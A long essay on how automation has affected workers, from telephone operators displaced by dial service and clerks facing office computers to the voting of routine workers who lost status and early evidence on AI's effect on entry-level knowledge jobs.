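The number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as it changed to dial. That removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs young women held there. National counts, calculated here from the study's census figures, give a much milder impression:

| Operators | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone industry, young white American-born women | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
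| Telephone industry, everyone else | 42,000 | 74,000 | 110,000 |
| Private switchboards, such as those in hotels and hospitals | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

The total number of operators fell by only about 5 percent in the 1930s, but the number of young operators in the telephone industry fell by about 60 percent. The occupation aged because hardly any newcomers were joining it. Companies still needed experienced women for long-distance and emergency calls, and the Depression probably made these women less willing to leave.

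### The women who already had the job

Historians usually follow people from one census to the next by name, which fails for women who change their surname when they marry. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to follow 27,473 operators over ten years. They compared most of these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Women with descendants interested in family history are easier to find this way, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

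Even in cities that kept their switchboards, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. Changing to dial lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, or about a third.

The loss was larger for women who had been at least 26 at the start, and so were more likely to have made a career of it. Ten years later, they were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger women. Among women of all ages who still worked, about one in ten ended up in a lower-paying occupation because of the change. On average, their occupations paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

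These estimates probably understate the harm. The census did not record wages until 1940, so the study uses the typical pay for each occupation and misses pay cuts within an occupation. Because censuses were ten years apart, it also misses spells of unemployment between them. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, which apparently left 27 without a job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less than before.

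### The women who would have had it next

Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job, be in school or be married as those in other cities. The estimated effect on their employment is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The change eliminated operator jobs held by 0.66 percent of all young women, so the data cannot quite rule out that none of these jobs was replaced, but they make a larger loss unlikely.

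The kinds of work they did are better evidence that other jobs appeared. These are the changes in the percentage of working young women in each occupation after a city changed to dial:

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs that paid about as well as the switchboard. Teenagers more often went into restaurants, which paid less, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. The next cohort still did much better than the women who had lost careers as operators.

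Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Help-wanted advertisements only partly support this explanation. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) found that advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after the change, but those for secretaries and stenographers did not rise. Women may also have crowded into the remaining jobs and pushed wages down. They found no sign of this, though their data cannot rule out a change of 10 percent.

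Advance notice may also have helped. Newspapers reported planned conversions, so a schoolgirl who read that the exchange would soon need few operators could learn to type instead.

Other employers did not always make up for the lost operator jobs. In the cities that the early Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after telephone exchanges changed to dial. The next cohort of young women therefore depended on whether other employers were hiring.

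### Why full automation took until 1978

Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889, but AT&T did not replace its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, until 4 June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to two problems.

Operators did much more than connect wires. They took requests, timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and accounts around them. In big cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers.

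In the paper's model, mechanizing one task saves *α*/2 on each activity that depends on it, but the company loses a benefit *β* if the rest of the activity is still manual. Mechanizing call switching alone therefore pays only if *α*/2 is greater than *β*. If the machine saves 10 and the mismatch costs 15, the company keeps its operators even though the machine is cheaper at the task. It mechanizes only once the machine improves or the company can change the surrounding work too.

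The second problem was that small towns gained little from dial service. An exchange with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Calls in larger exchanges therefore had to pass through more operators, and each call cost more. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain a delay of decades. Publicly owned telephone services were no quicker, as Britain took from 1912 to 1976 and Australia from 1912 to 1991.

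Telephone exchanges converted slowly, which spread the job losses over sixty years and thousands of towns. Newspapers covered the losses, and around 1940 Congress held hearings at which AT&T executives faced representatives of the operators' unions. Some people feared then that machines would take over the whole service within a few years. The change took almost forty years, and most women who might have become operators in that time had never held the job, so they had no job loss to protest.

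### Computers in the office

Businesses began using large computers for payrolls and billing in the 1950s. To find out what happened to the clerks, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics traced 2,808 employees at 18 companies whose work had gone to a computer (Weinberg 1960, *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*). It recorded each person's job six months before the computer arrived and a year afterwards.

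| What had happened to them | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,059 | 439 |
| New position in the company | 724 | 159 |
| Quit | 322 | 6 |
| Layoff | 9 | 0 |
| Retirement, death, leave or dismissal for other reasons | 50 | 40 |

The units the computer affected shrank by about a quarter with only nine layoffs. Preparing for the computer took nearly three years on average, and managers used the time to stop hiring, schedule overtime instead of recruiting, and take on married women as temporary staff. One insurance company expected its young women and the men likely to be drafted to leave anyway, so it moved them to units that would get computers later.

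Most of those who moved went to similar clerical work that they could learn on the job. Employers usually protected their pay. One man who had run tabulating machines for 23 years moved to a routine job several grades lower but kept his salary. About 5 percent of supervisors moved to more or less routine work and probably lost some prestige.

Few clerks moved into the new computer jobs. Only 52 of the 915 people in those jobs came from the units that had lost work to the machine. Companies typically chose men aged 25 to 34 with some college education to plan and write the programs, and passed over most women and older workers.

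Employers probably could not have matched this record in harder times. The moves took place during the boom of 1955–57, when clerks could quit and find other work, and the companies were large, with other departments to put people in. The study also stopped a year after each computer arrived, and one company laid people off at the end of 1958, after its business had shrunk.

Total office employment at 17 of the companies still rose by 7 percent between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment nationwide rose by about 15 percent. The companies with computers may therefore have hired fewer newcomers than they would have without them. People they did not hire could look elsewhere, because clerical work was still expanding. It employed 1 in 20 American workers in 1910 and 1 in 7 by 1960.

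### The routine-task model

Clerical work grew faster than other work until around 1980, and some clerical jobs then began to disappear. The standard explanation comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers replace people in routine, rule-based work but make them more productive at non-routine work such as solving unfamiliar problems, persuading and managing. Copying figures between ledgers, for example, is routine work.

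In their model, output is

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−*β*</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>*β*</sup>,

where *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine work that people do, *C* is routine work that computers do, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine work, and *β* is the importance of non-routine work. Because *L*<sub>R</sub> and *C* are perfect substitutes, pay for routine work falls with the price of computers. Employers then use much more routine work, most of it by machine, which makes each hour of non-routine work worth more.

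Suppose the two kinds of work are equally important, so *β* is one half, and a unit of either pays 1. If computers then halve the price of routine work, the price of non-routine work doubles. Three invented clerks, each able to do 100 units of routine work a week, now fare very differently:

| Clerk | Non-routine units she could do instead | Old weekly pay | Best new weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
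| A | 20 | 100 | 50 (stays in routine work) |
| B | 40 | 100 | 80 (moves) |
| C | 90 | 100 | 180 (moves) |

Average pay rises from 100 to about 103, but two of the three clerks are worse off. A girl still at school might train to be like clerk C, but clerk A, at fifty, probably cannot. The model therefore predicts the same split that Feigenbaum and Gross found among operators.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested their account on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, using the Labor Department's descriptions of what each occupation involves. Industries that adopted computers faster moved away from routine work faster. They estimated that this shift could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. Secretaries, for example, did less typing and shorthand and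 took over some tasks that managers had once done.

### Which clerical jobs grew first and fell later

Early computers reduced the work of posting and checking records but created new clerical jobs entering data. Keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards, multiplied in the 1960s and vanished once clerks could type straight into a computer. Companies also began collecting information that had been too expensive to process before, which gave other clerks more to do. Typists and secretaries were safe until word processors and then personal computers let managers type their own letters.

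The US government's household survey counted about 3.9 million secretaries, 2 million bookkeepers and 900,000 typists in 1983. By 2000 the number of secretaries had fallen to about 2.6 million. Since 2003 the survey has counted administrative assistants with secretaries, and the combined group was about 3.1 million in 2010. That year the survey also counted about 1.3 million bookkeepers and 140,000 typists and word processors. All three groups have shrunk further since.

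The number of secretaries fell by about 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 2000. If people work for forty years, retirement alone removes about 2.5 percent of an evenly aged workforce each year. Employers could therefore have cut the number of secretaries by a third without dismissing any, although some did. The number of typists fell by about 7 percent a year, too fast for retirement alone to explain, but many typists had the skills for other office jobs.

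### Strikes, contracts and union drives

Operators had once been militant. In April 1919 several thousand of them in New England, led by Julia O'Connor, stopped most telephone service in the region for six days and won higher pay. A second strike in 1923 failed, and by then company-run unions had replaced the independent ones. After adjusting for population, cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940. AT&T may have preferred to automate where workers had organized, but Feigenbaum and Gross find that population explains far more of the difference in dial adoption between cities.

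Office unions in the 1950s bargained over how computers were introduced. Seven of the 20 offices in Weinberg's wider survey had unions, none of which opposed the computers. Three contracts required advance notice, one of them at least 90 days before the office moved more work to the computer. The most generous agreement, for a railroad's clerks, protected displaced clerks' pay for up to five years and gave laid-off clerks either a lump sum or unemployment benefits for up to five years.

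Most contracts also used seniority to decide who would move or leave. This protected incumbents but left newcomers with fewer openings, the reverse of what happened at AT&T.

A broader campaign began in Boston in 1973, when office workers founded the group 9to5. Its leaders set up a union branch in 1975, and in 1981 they formed a national union for office workers with the Service Employees International Union. They campaigned on low pay, on bosses who treated secretaries as servants, and later on the health effects of computer screens. Some of the best-known victories for clerical unions came at universities. Yale's clerical and technical workers struck for ten weeks in 1984 and won a contract, and Harvard's voted to unionize in 1988. Banks and insurance companies, which employed far more clerks, remained mostly non-union, and insurers, unlike universities, can move their offices to another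 state to escape a union.

### Why there was so little conflict

High turnover made both dismissals and organizing less common. A woman who expected to leave in two years had little reason to risk her job for a contract that would mainly benefit her successors. Many employers had helped create that turnover by refusing to hire married women or making women leave when they married. AT&T preferred single women when it could get them but applied the policy loosely, and by 1940 two in five operators in the telephone industry were married.

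Turnover explains why few operators were left to complain, but not why the young women who would have replaced them were quiet. Growing demand for office and restaurant work explains that better. The Depression provides the closest test. Turnover among young operators had been high everywhere, but fewer young women found work after the change to dial in places where the local economy collapsed. No organized protest is known to have followed even in those places, so demand cannot be the whole explanation.

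Gender is the hardest reason to weigh because nearly all operators and most typists and secretaries were women, leaving few men in the same jobs to compare them with. Families and employers often treated a woman's wage as temporary. An older operator who stopped looking for work usually disappeared from the unemployment figures, and her neighbours might have thought of her as a housewife. Male union leaders rarely made organizing clerks a priority. Unlike samurai and Chinese degree holders, these women also had no political office to lose.

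New York's newspaper printers, nearly all men with long careers and a powerful union, offer a rough comparison. In 1962 they began a 114-day strike, partly over automated typesetting. In 1974 their union let two of the city's newspapers automate as they wished in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The papers then shrank their composing rooms as the printers retired.

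## Losing rank without losing work: how office workers have voted

Office clerks rarely went on strike over computers and never rebelled, but they could vote against the parties that governed while their occupations shrank. Their grievance may have been status loss, a fall in rank relative to other groups, which can happen even to people whose jobs and pay are safe. A bookkeeper who once earned as much as a young engineer and now earns half as much as one has lost rank, even if her salary has kept up with prices.

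Since about 2000, western European workers in shrinking routine occupations have leaned towards the radical right, and those who kept their jobs have leaned that way more than those who lost them. The effect is modest and may not appear among university graduates. The evidence is weaker for the best-known example, the German clerks who supposedly flocked to the Nazis around 1930.

### German and American clerks between the wars

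The Nazi Party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928, 18.3 percent in 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932. Many observers looked for the new voters among Germany's roughly 3.5 million salaried employees, such as clerks, bookkeepers and shop assistants. Many of these employees earned little more than skilled workers but thought of themselves as middle class. In 1930 the sociologist Theodor Geiger wrote of a panic in the middle classes, which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset later turned into a general explanation of fascism. Lipset thought the German and Italian middle classes had been squeezed between large industries and a politically stronger working class, according to Ciccolini's *Who Is Left Behind?*, a 2025 study of European voters.

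The historian Jürgen Kocka started from this view in *White Collar Workers in America, 1890–1940* (1980) and asked why American clerks had not moved to the far right. They too had lost jobs and pay in the Depression, yet most supported Roosevelt's New Deal, and some joined unions alongside manual workers.

His answer was that German clerks had an official rank to defend. German employers had long treated office staff as a kind of private civil servant, and a law of 1911 gave salaried employees their own pension insurance, separate from that of manual workers. One of the largest clerks' unions was nationalist and antisemitic and admitted neither Jews nor women. American law did not separate office workers from factory workers in a comparable way. Divisions between skilled and unskilled workers, or between native-born Americans and immigrants, often mattered more in the United States, so a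 clerk gave up less status by siding with manual workers.

If Kocka was right, losing income does more political damage where the state has given a group a formal rank. In that respect, German clerks would resemble samurai and Chinese degree holders more than American typists.

But German clerks may not have been especially likely to vote Nazi. In *Hitlers Wähler* (1991), the political scientist Jürgen Falter estimated how different groups had voted by combining election results with census data for towns and rural districts, since nobody had polled German voters at the time. He found that salaried employees supported the Nazis at about the average rate, or slightly below it. Self-employed people, including farmers, supported them more. Religion mattered more than occupation, and Protestants were roughly twice as likely as Catholics to vote Nazi. Up to two in five Nazi voters came from the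 working class.

Estimates of this kind are uncertain because they infer how groups voted from district results. If a district with many clerks gave the Nazis 30 percent, the votes could have come from the clerks or from their neighbours. Falter's methods reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Salaried employees were over-represented among the party's members, which may be why contemporaries thought of clerks as typical Nazis.

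Falter's result weakens Kocka's explanation more than his comparison with America. If clerks voted like the average German in July 1932, more than a third of those who turned out backed the Nazis, and no American fascist party came close to that share. But a separate pension law cannot explain much of the clerks' Nazi vote if Germans it did not cover were just as likely to vote Nazi.

The Nazis also tended to do worse where unemployment was high, and unemployed manual workers more often turned to the Communists. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues found that the Nazis gained most among people hurt by the Depression but at little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers and self-employed professionals. Researchers have found something similar in modern Europe.

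### Measuring a fall in rank

The simplest way to measure rank is to ask people where they think they stand in society. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025) summarizes work by Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, which found that by this measure men without a college degree have lost a good deal of status in many European countries and the United States since the early 1990s. But voters may be more likely to say they have lost status if they are already angry or if politicians have told them so, so researchers also look for measures that do not depend on what voters say.

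Ciccolini uses income. He divides workers into 15 occupational classes and gives each class a "positional income",

ln[(*y* / *P*₁₀) / (*P*₉₀ / *y*)],

where *y* is the average household income of the class, *P*₁₀ is the income below which the poorest tenth of households fall, and *P*₉₀ is the income above which the richest tenth begin. The measure is zero when a class is as far from the poor as from the rich. It falls when the class drifts towards the poor, even if its own income is rising.

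In Sweden from 2003 to 2019, *P*₁₀ rose by 15 percent after inflation and *P*₉₀ by 35 percent. By the formula, a class needed income growth of about 25 percent to keep its place.

| Swedish class | Growth in income | Change in positional income |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled service workers | 18% | −0.12 |
| Sociocultural professionals, such as doctors | 26% | Almost none |
| Higher-level managers | 37% | +0.18 |

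Low-skilled service workers could afford more than before and had still lost rank.

Ciccolini linked these measures to 23,598 voters in 23 elections held in 11 western European countries between 2008 and 2019. He estimated how the probability of voting for the populist radical right varied with how far a voter's class had risen or fallen over five years, controlling for the change in the class's absolute income and for the voter's age, sex, education and migration background. These parties want a country for natives only, strict law and order, and rule by the "pure people" instead of a corrupt elite. They oppose liberal democracy but not elections, so voting for them is a milder form of radicalization than voting Nazi was.

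The radical right won about 14 percent of voters whose class had fallen in rank by a typical amount and 11 percent of those whose class had risen by a typical amount. A fall of one standard deviation, about 0.12, raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 1.7 percentage points. Education had more than twice that effect. A fall in rank did not change turnout, but both the left and the centre-right did worse among voters whose class had fallen.

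Ciccolini argues that people who are falling behind may turn to the radical right rather than the left because one group can rise in rank only if another falls. Left-wing parties promise to raise the incomes of the poor, which would bring the poor closer to a clerk who already feels she is slipping. Most people also tend to regard the existing order as fair, so a fall within it feels like an injustice, and the radical right promises to restore the old order.

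The measure treats the poor catching up and the rich pulling away as the same kind of loss, though people may feel very differently about the two. It also assigns everyone the average of their class, so a bank clerk who has just had a large pay rise counts as falling if other clerks' pay has stagnated.

### The workers who stayed

When an occupation shrinks by attrition, most people already in it keep their jobs. *Automation and public support* (Im et al.) cites studies showing that routine work in Europe has declined mainly because fewer people enter it, and that only a minority of routine workers become unemployed. In an article for LSE, the political scientists Thomas Kurer and Bruno Palier call those who remain "survivors". They usually have permanent contracts and earn more than the lowest-paid workers, but their pay stagnates while that of highly skilled workers grows.

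Kurer and Palier argue that automation is more likely than globalization to provoke a political reaction because of whom it hurts. Globalization mainly hurt people with the fewest skills, many of whom do not vote. Automation has hurt the lower middle class, a large group whose members are used to security and know how to make themselves heard. Most of them are neither unemployed nor poor, so they do not show up in the usual measures of hardship.

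In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that return to the same people year after year (panel data) to track how routine workers' political choices in Britain, Germany and Switzerland changed when their jobs did. He concludes that a sense of relative decline, rather than poverty, drives support for conservative parties and especially for right-wing populists. His earlier conference paper of the same title describes what happened to those who left routine work, and Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, describe how the unemployed behaved.

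| What happened to the routine worker | Political response |
|---|---|
| Stayed in a routine job | More support for conservatives and especially right-wing populists |
| Moved to a better job | That support faded |
| Moved to a worse job | That support faded |
| Became unemployed | Tended to abstain |

Workers who leave routine jobs may differ from those who stay in ways that also affect their votes. For instance, a young clerk with a degree is more likely to move up, and less likely to vote for the radical right whether or not that happens. To adjust for this, the conference paper uses a marginal structural model, which gives more weight to people whose job histories were unusual for someone with their characteristics, so that the groups resemble each other in everything the surveys recorded. The model cannot adjust for traits the surveys did not record, such as how optimistic a person already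 was.

Voting therefore follows a different pattern from revolt. In the earlier worked example, the man with neither a job nor compensation was the most likely to fight because he had nothing to give up. A man with a salary stays out of a revolt because he could lose that salary, but he gives up almost nothing by voting. People without work often stop taking part in politics altogether, while a worker who fears losing his place still has a reason to vote.

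Research has also linked other kinds of insecurity to radical-right voting. Gallego and Kurer cite a 2019 study of western Europe, also led by Zhen Jie Im, which found a link between the risk of automation and radical-right voting among people who were just about managing on their income, but not among those who found it difficult to live on it. In the Equitable Growth essay, the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi describes work he did with Kurer on 11 European countries between 2002 and 2018. They measured a person's risk of unemployment by the share of people of the same occupation, age group and sex who were out of work. As that risk went from low to high, the predicted probability of voting for the far right rose from 6 to 15 percent. The change from low to high risk is much larger than Ciccolini's typical rise and fall, so the two results are not directly comparable. A partner's risk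 of unemployment also mattered, even for people whose own jobs were safe.

These workers may have lost more than rank. A paper described in Sociology Lens' *Technology and precariousness* finds that jobs have got worse for workers with intermediate education, who have joined low-skilled workers in lacking good conditions. Some of those who kept their jobs may therefore be reacting to worse conditions as much as to what they fear.

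Clerks and factory workers seldom blame the machines. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why people may blame immigration or foreign trade instead: technological change is gradual and hard to see, people find stories about conflict between groups more convincing than stories about software, and politicians gain more from attacking immigrants or imports than from attacking computers. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that people are more resigned to a loss caused by a machine than to one caused by a decree. They must first know that the machine is responsible, and voters who blame immigration can also blame the government that allowed it.

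### Falling short of one's parents

People can also lose rank between generations, as when a manager's son works in a warehouse. The effect on voting is hard to study because the son's vote might reflect his upbringing, his coworkers or the loss of rank itself.

*Downward Class Mobility and Far-Right Party Support in Western Europe* (Gugushvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, 2025) uses a diagonal reference model to separate the effects of people's parents' class, their own class, and the fall from one to the other. The model's baseline is people who have stayed in their parents' class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 percent of professionals with professional parents vote for the far right, and 16 percent of manual workers with working-class parents do. If both classes influence a person equally, a manual worker with professional parents should have an 11 percent chance of voting for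 the far right. If the real figure is 18 percent, the model attributes the other 7 points to the fall.

In five rounds of the European Social Survey, people who fell from the salariat, the class of managers and professionals, to the working class were the most likely to support the far right. They were less satisfied with their lives and less secure in their income, and both factors partly explained their support. Distrust of politicians and hostility to immigration did not explain it, although both are common among far-right voters. The effect of falling in class also depended on the country's overall level of social mobility.

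These voters have usually lost money as well as rank, so their votes are poor evidence for the effect of losing rank alone. They are also a small part of the far right's electorate, because few children of managers and professionals become manual workers.

In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) compare people's occupational status with the status they might have expected to reach. They used German household surveys and machine learning to predict each person's status from the father's job and education and from the person's own childhood, including school grades and region. They call actual status minus predicted status "status discordance". For example, someone predicted to reach 60 on a status scale who reaches 45 has a discordance of −15.

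This comes close to measuring Gurr's relative deprivation, the gap between what people feel entitled to and what they can get. But the prediction is only a stand-in for what people expected. A doctor's daughter who always wanted to be a potter, and became one, counts as disappointed even if she is happy.

People whose status fell short of what their background predicted were more likely to abstain, less attached to mainstream parties and more likely to support radical ones. Whether they chose the radical left or the radical right depended partly on education and occupation, as Kurer and van Staalduinen had expected. They reasoned that a factory worker's child might want to return to an economy that had treated his father well. A lawyer's child who graduates into insecure, badly paid work has less reason to miss that economy and might prefer a party that promises a different one. In Germany,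 people who had done better than their background predicted still outnumbered those who had done worse.

### Whether welfare policy helps

Generous benefits should calm voters if they are reacting to the cost of losing a job, but may do little if they are reacting to losing rank, because a pension does not restore an occupation's standing. Japan's government met the same difficulty in 1876, when its bonds replaced the samurai's income but not their right to wear swords, which had marked their rank.

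The political scientist Jane Gingrich used international survey data in a 2019 study and found that workers in highly routine occupations were more likely than others to vote for the populist right, but also for the mainstream left. They were no less likely to vote for populists in countries that spent more on early retirement and public services, or gave workers more legal protection. Gallego and Kurer wrote in 2022 that hers was the only careful study to have compared countries on this point.

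Some labour-market policies may even be associated with more radical-right voting. In surveys from 14 European countries between 2014 and 2018, strong protection against dismissal and high spending on active labour-market policy were associated with more radical-right voting among highly specialized workers and among routine workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and packers. Active labour-market policy includes retraining and help with finding work. One possible reason for the pattern is that people in work resent large, visible programmes for the unemployed, especially if they think immigrants benefit. Im et al. argue that routine workers may support workfare, which makes benefits conditional on accepting work or training, even though those at risk of losing their jobs might one day have to meet its conditions.

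These findings do not show that the programmes cause the votes, because a government may spend more on retraining when its industries are in trouble, and the same trouble may push voters to the right. Fourteen countries are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence.

There is also evidence that welfare helps. Halikiopoulou and Vlandas found in 2016 that higher unemployment went with more far-right support in European Parliament elections only where benefits or protection against dismissal were weak. This need not conflict with Gingrich's result. Benefits reduce the harm of unemployment, but many of the routine workers in her study had jobs and may have worried about something that benefits do not replace.

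Abou-Chadi thinks that cuts to public services and the safety net have given the far right grievances to exploit. He considers reversing the cuts necessary, but expects this to work slowly and not be enough. Silja Häusermann, a political scientist in Zurich, is more doubtful. In her essay *The Future of Work*, she points out that skilled factory workers already have better benefits than most people at the bottom of the labour market, but resent their loss of standing. Retraining programmes mostly aim to bring women into service work, for which skilled factory workers are poorly prepared. She suggests that society would have to learn to respect people for activities other than standard paid work, which is much harder than raising benefits.

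### How much of this applies to people with degrees

Most of the voters in this research have less education than today's programmers, lawyers and analysts. Ciccolini found that status loss affected people with low or medium education, while university graduates seemed to be immune. He suggests that people must recognize a loss of status before they react to it, and that education may affect how they judge their own position. He also notes that education may partly stand in for skills or values.

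Many right-wing populist voters were not office workers. Häusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, attributes the rise of right-wing populist parties to skilled and routine workers in manufacturing, and finds that the service workers with the least secure jobs mostly abstain. Kurer's group of routine workers includes machine operators as well as clerks, so findings about the whole group may be less true of clerks.

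Most clerks are also women, and researchers disagree about whether women react to status loss as men do. Ciccolini found no difference. Kurer and van Staalduinen expected a weaker reaction among women, partly because women as a group have advanced so much at work that an individual setback may not feel like a loss of status.

Graduates also start from a different political position. Abou-Chadi, Mitteregger and Mudde find in *Left Behind by the Working Class?* that the better-educated voters who left western Europe's social democratic parties mostly went to Green and social-liberal parties. Only a small proportion of the working class supports the radical right, and few of the radical right's voters used to be social democrats. Graduates who lose rank may well turn to the radical left or stop voting rather than support the radical right, and Kurer and van Staalduinen's reasoning about the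 lawyer's child supports this. But this prediction is drawn from people whose careers disappointed them for other reasons.

Skilled workers have mostly gained from computers, and this has affected how they vote. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll used British panel data and industry figures on technology investment to study the "ordinary winners" of digitalization. As this investment slowly raised their wages, these workers became more likely to vote for the governing party, particularly when the centre-right was in power. This suggests that governments have relied on skilled workers' satisfaction without having to do much to earn it. But we cannot tell from the study how the same people would vote if technology began to lower their pay.

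The link between occupation and voting also doesn't prove that one causes the other. People choose their jobs, and someone who values order and familiarity may prefer both routine work and conservative politics. Western Europe also went through a financial crisis and a large rise in immigration in the same years. Kurer's panel data help because they follow the same person before and after a job change, but the job changes were not randomly assigned.

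Gallego and Kurer describe another approach, by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, which uses the job a person would probably have had before automation rather than his current one. A young man whose background would once have led to a factory job may now work in a shop. His current job looks safe from robots, although they may be the reason he has it. The researchers gave each person a score that combined his past likelihood of entering each occupation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast his region had adopted robots. In 13 western European countries, people with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right. The method covers people who never got the job they would once have had as well as workers who lost it, but it measures exposure to industrial robots, which offices do not use.

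## What AI has done so far to knowledge workers' jobs and pay

Unlike industrial robots, AI can do a good deal of office work, but by late 2026 few American knowledge workers had lost a job they already held to it. The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. As in China after the government abolished the civil service exams in 1905, the people hurt so far are mostly those trying to enter the profession, though this time no government made the decision. Economists still disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused.

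### What AI agents can do in an office

Many AI models now work as agents, which take a task from a user and search files, write code or draft documents until they finish it. As of December 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that by 2025 AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half of the time in a test of economically valuable tasks.

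Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could help with many of its tasks. Exposure does not predict job losses. A lawyer whose software drafts contracts may take on more clients, or her firm may hire one fewer junior lawyer.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining, and is summarized in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, not to layoffs.

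The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old growth rate would have lasted. The fall of 700,000 doesn't, and employers could have cut that many jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who left. The fall comes to about 2 percent of white-collar jobs in three and a half years, or 0.6 percent a year, and about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year.

AI is only one possible reason for the cuts, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) traces job losses in finance, insurance, information and business services back to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. Output in these industries has kept growing. Automation would let output grow while employment falls, but so would companies cutting staff they never needed.

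Job advertisements give slightly clearer evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. But technology companies use a lot of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of that earlier hiring.

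*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the companies behind RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. These companies have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, although it is hard to say whether they want the effect to look large or small.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American payroll processor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

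Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI, which include software developers and customer service representatives. It rose by about 10 percent in the three less exposed groups. If employment in both sets of groups had started at 100, it would now be 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the others, or 19 percent lower. When the economists first published their findings in August 2025, the same calculation gave 15 percent.

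Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Overall employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, but a gap in hiring between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022.

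Employment fell most in occupations where usage records for Anthropic's model Claude show people handing it whole tasks. It was flat or rising where people mostly work together with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. For example, AI could more easily replace what a new analyst learned from textbooks than an older colleague's knowledge of which client will object to a forecast.

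That would explain why incumbents have done well, but they gained their tacit knowledge in entry-level jobs. The Burning Glass researchers warn that young people may lose the chance to do the same.

Young women are more exposed to AI than young men. In payroll data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, 44 percent of women aged 22 to 25 worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32 percent of men that age. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in those occupations has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year for these women and 2.5 percent a year for the men.

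The lab's figures show a similar split by age within single occupations. Employment of customer service representatives, such as call-centre staff, has fallen noticeably among those aged 30 or under and grown among older ones. Employment trends differ little by age among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI.

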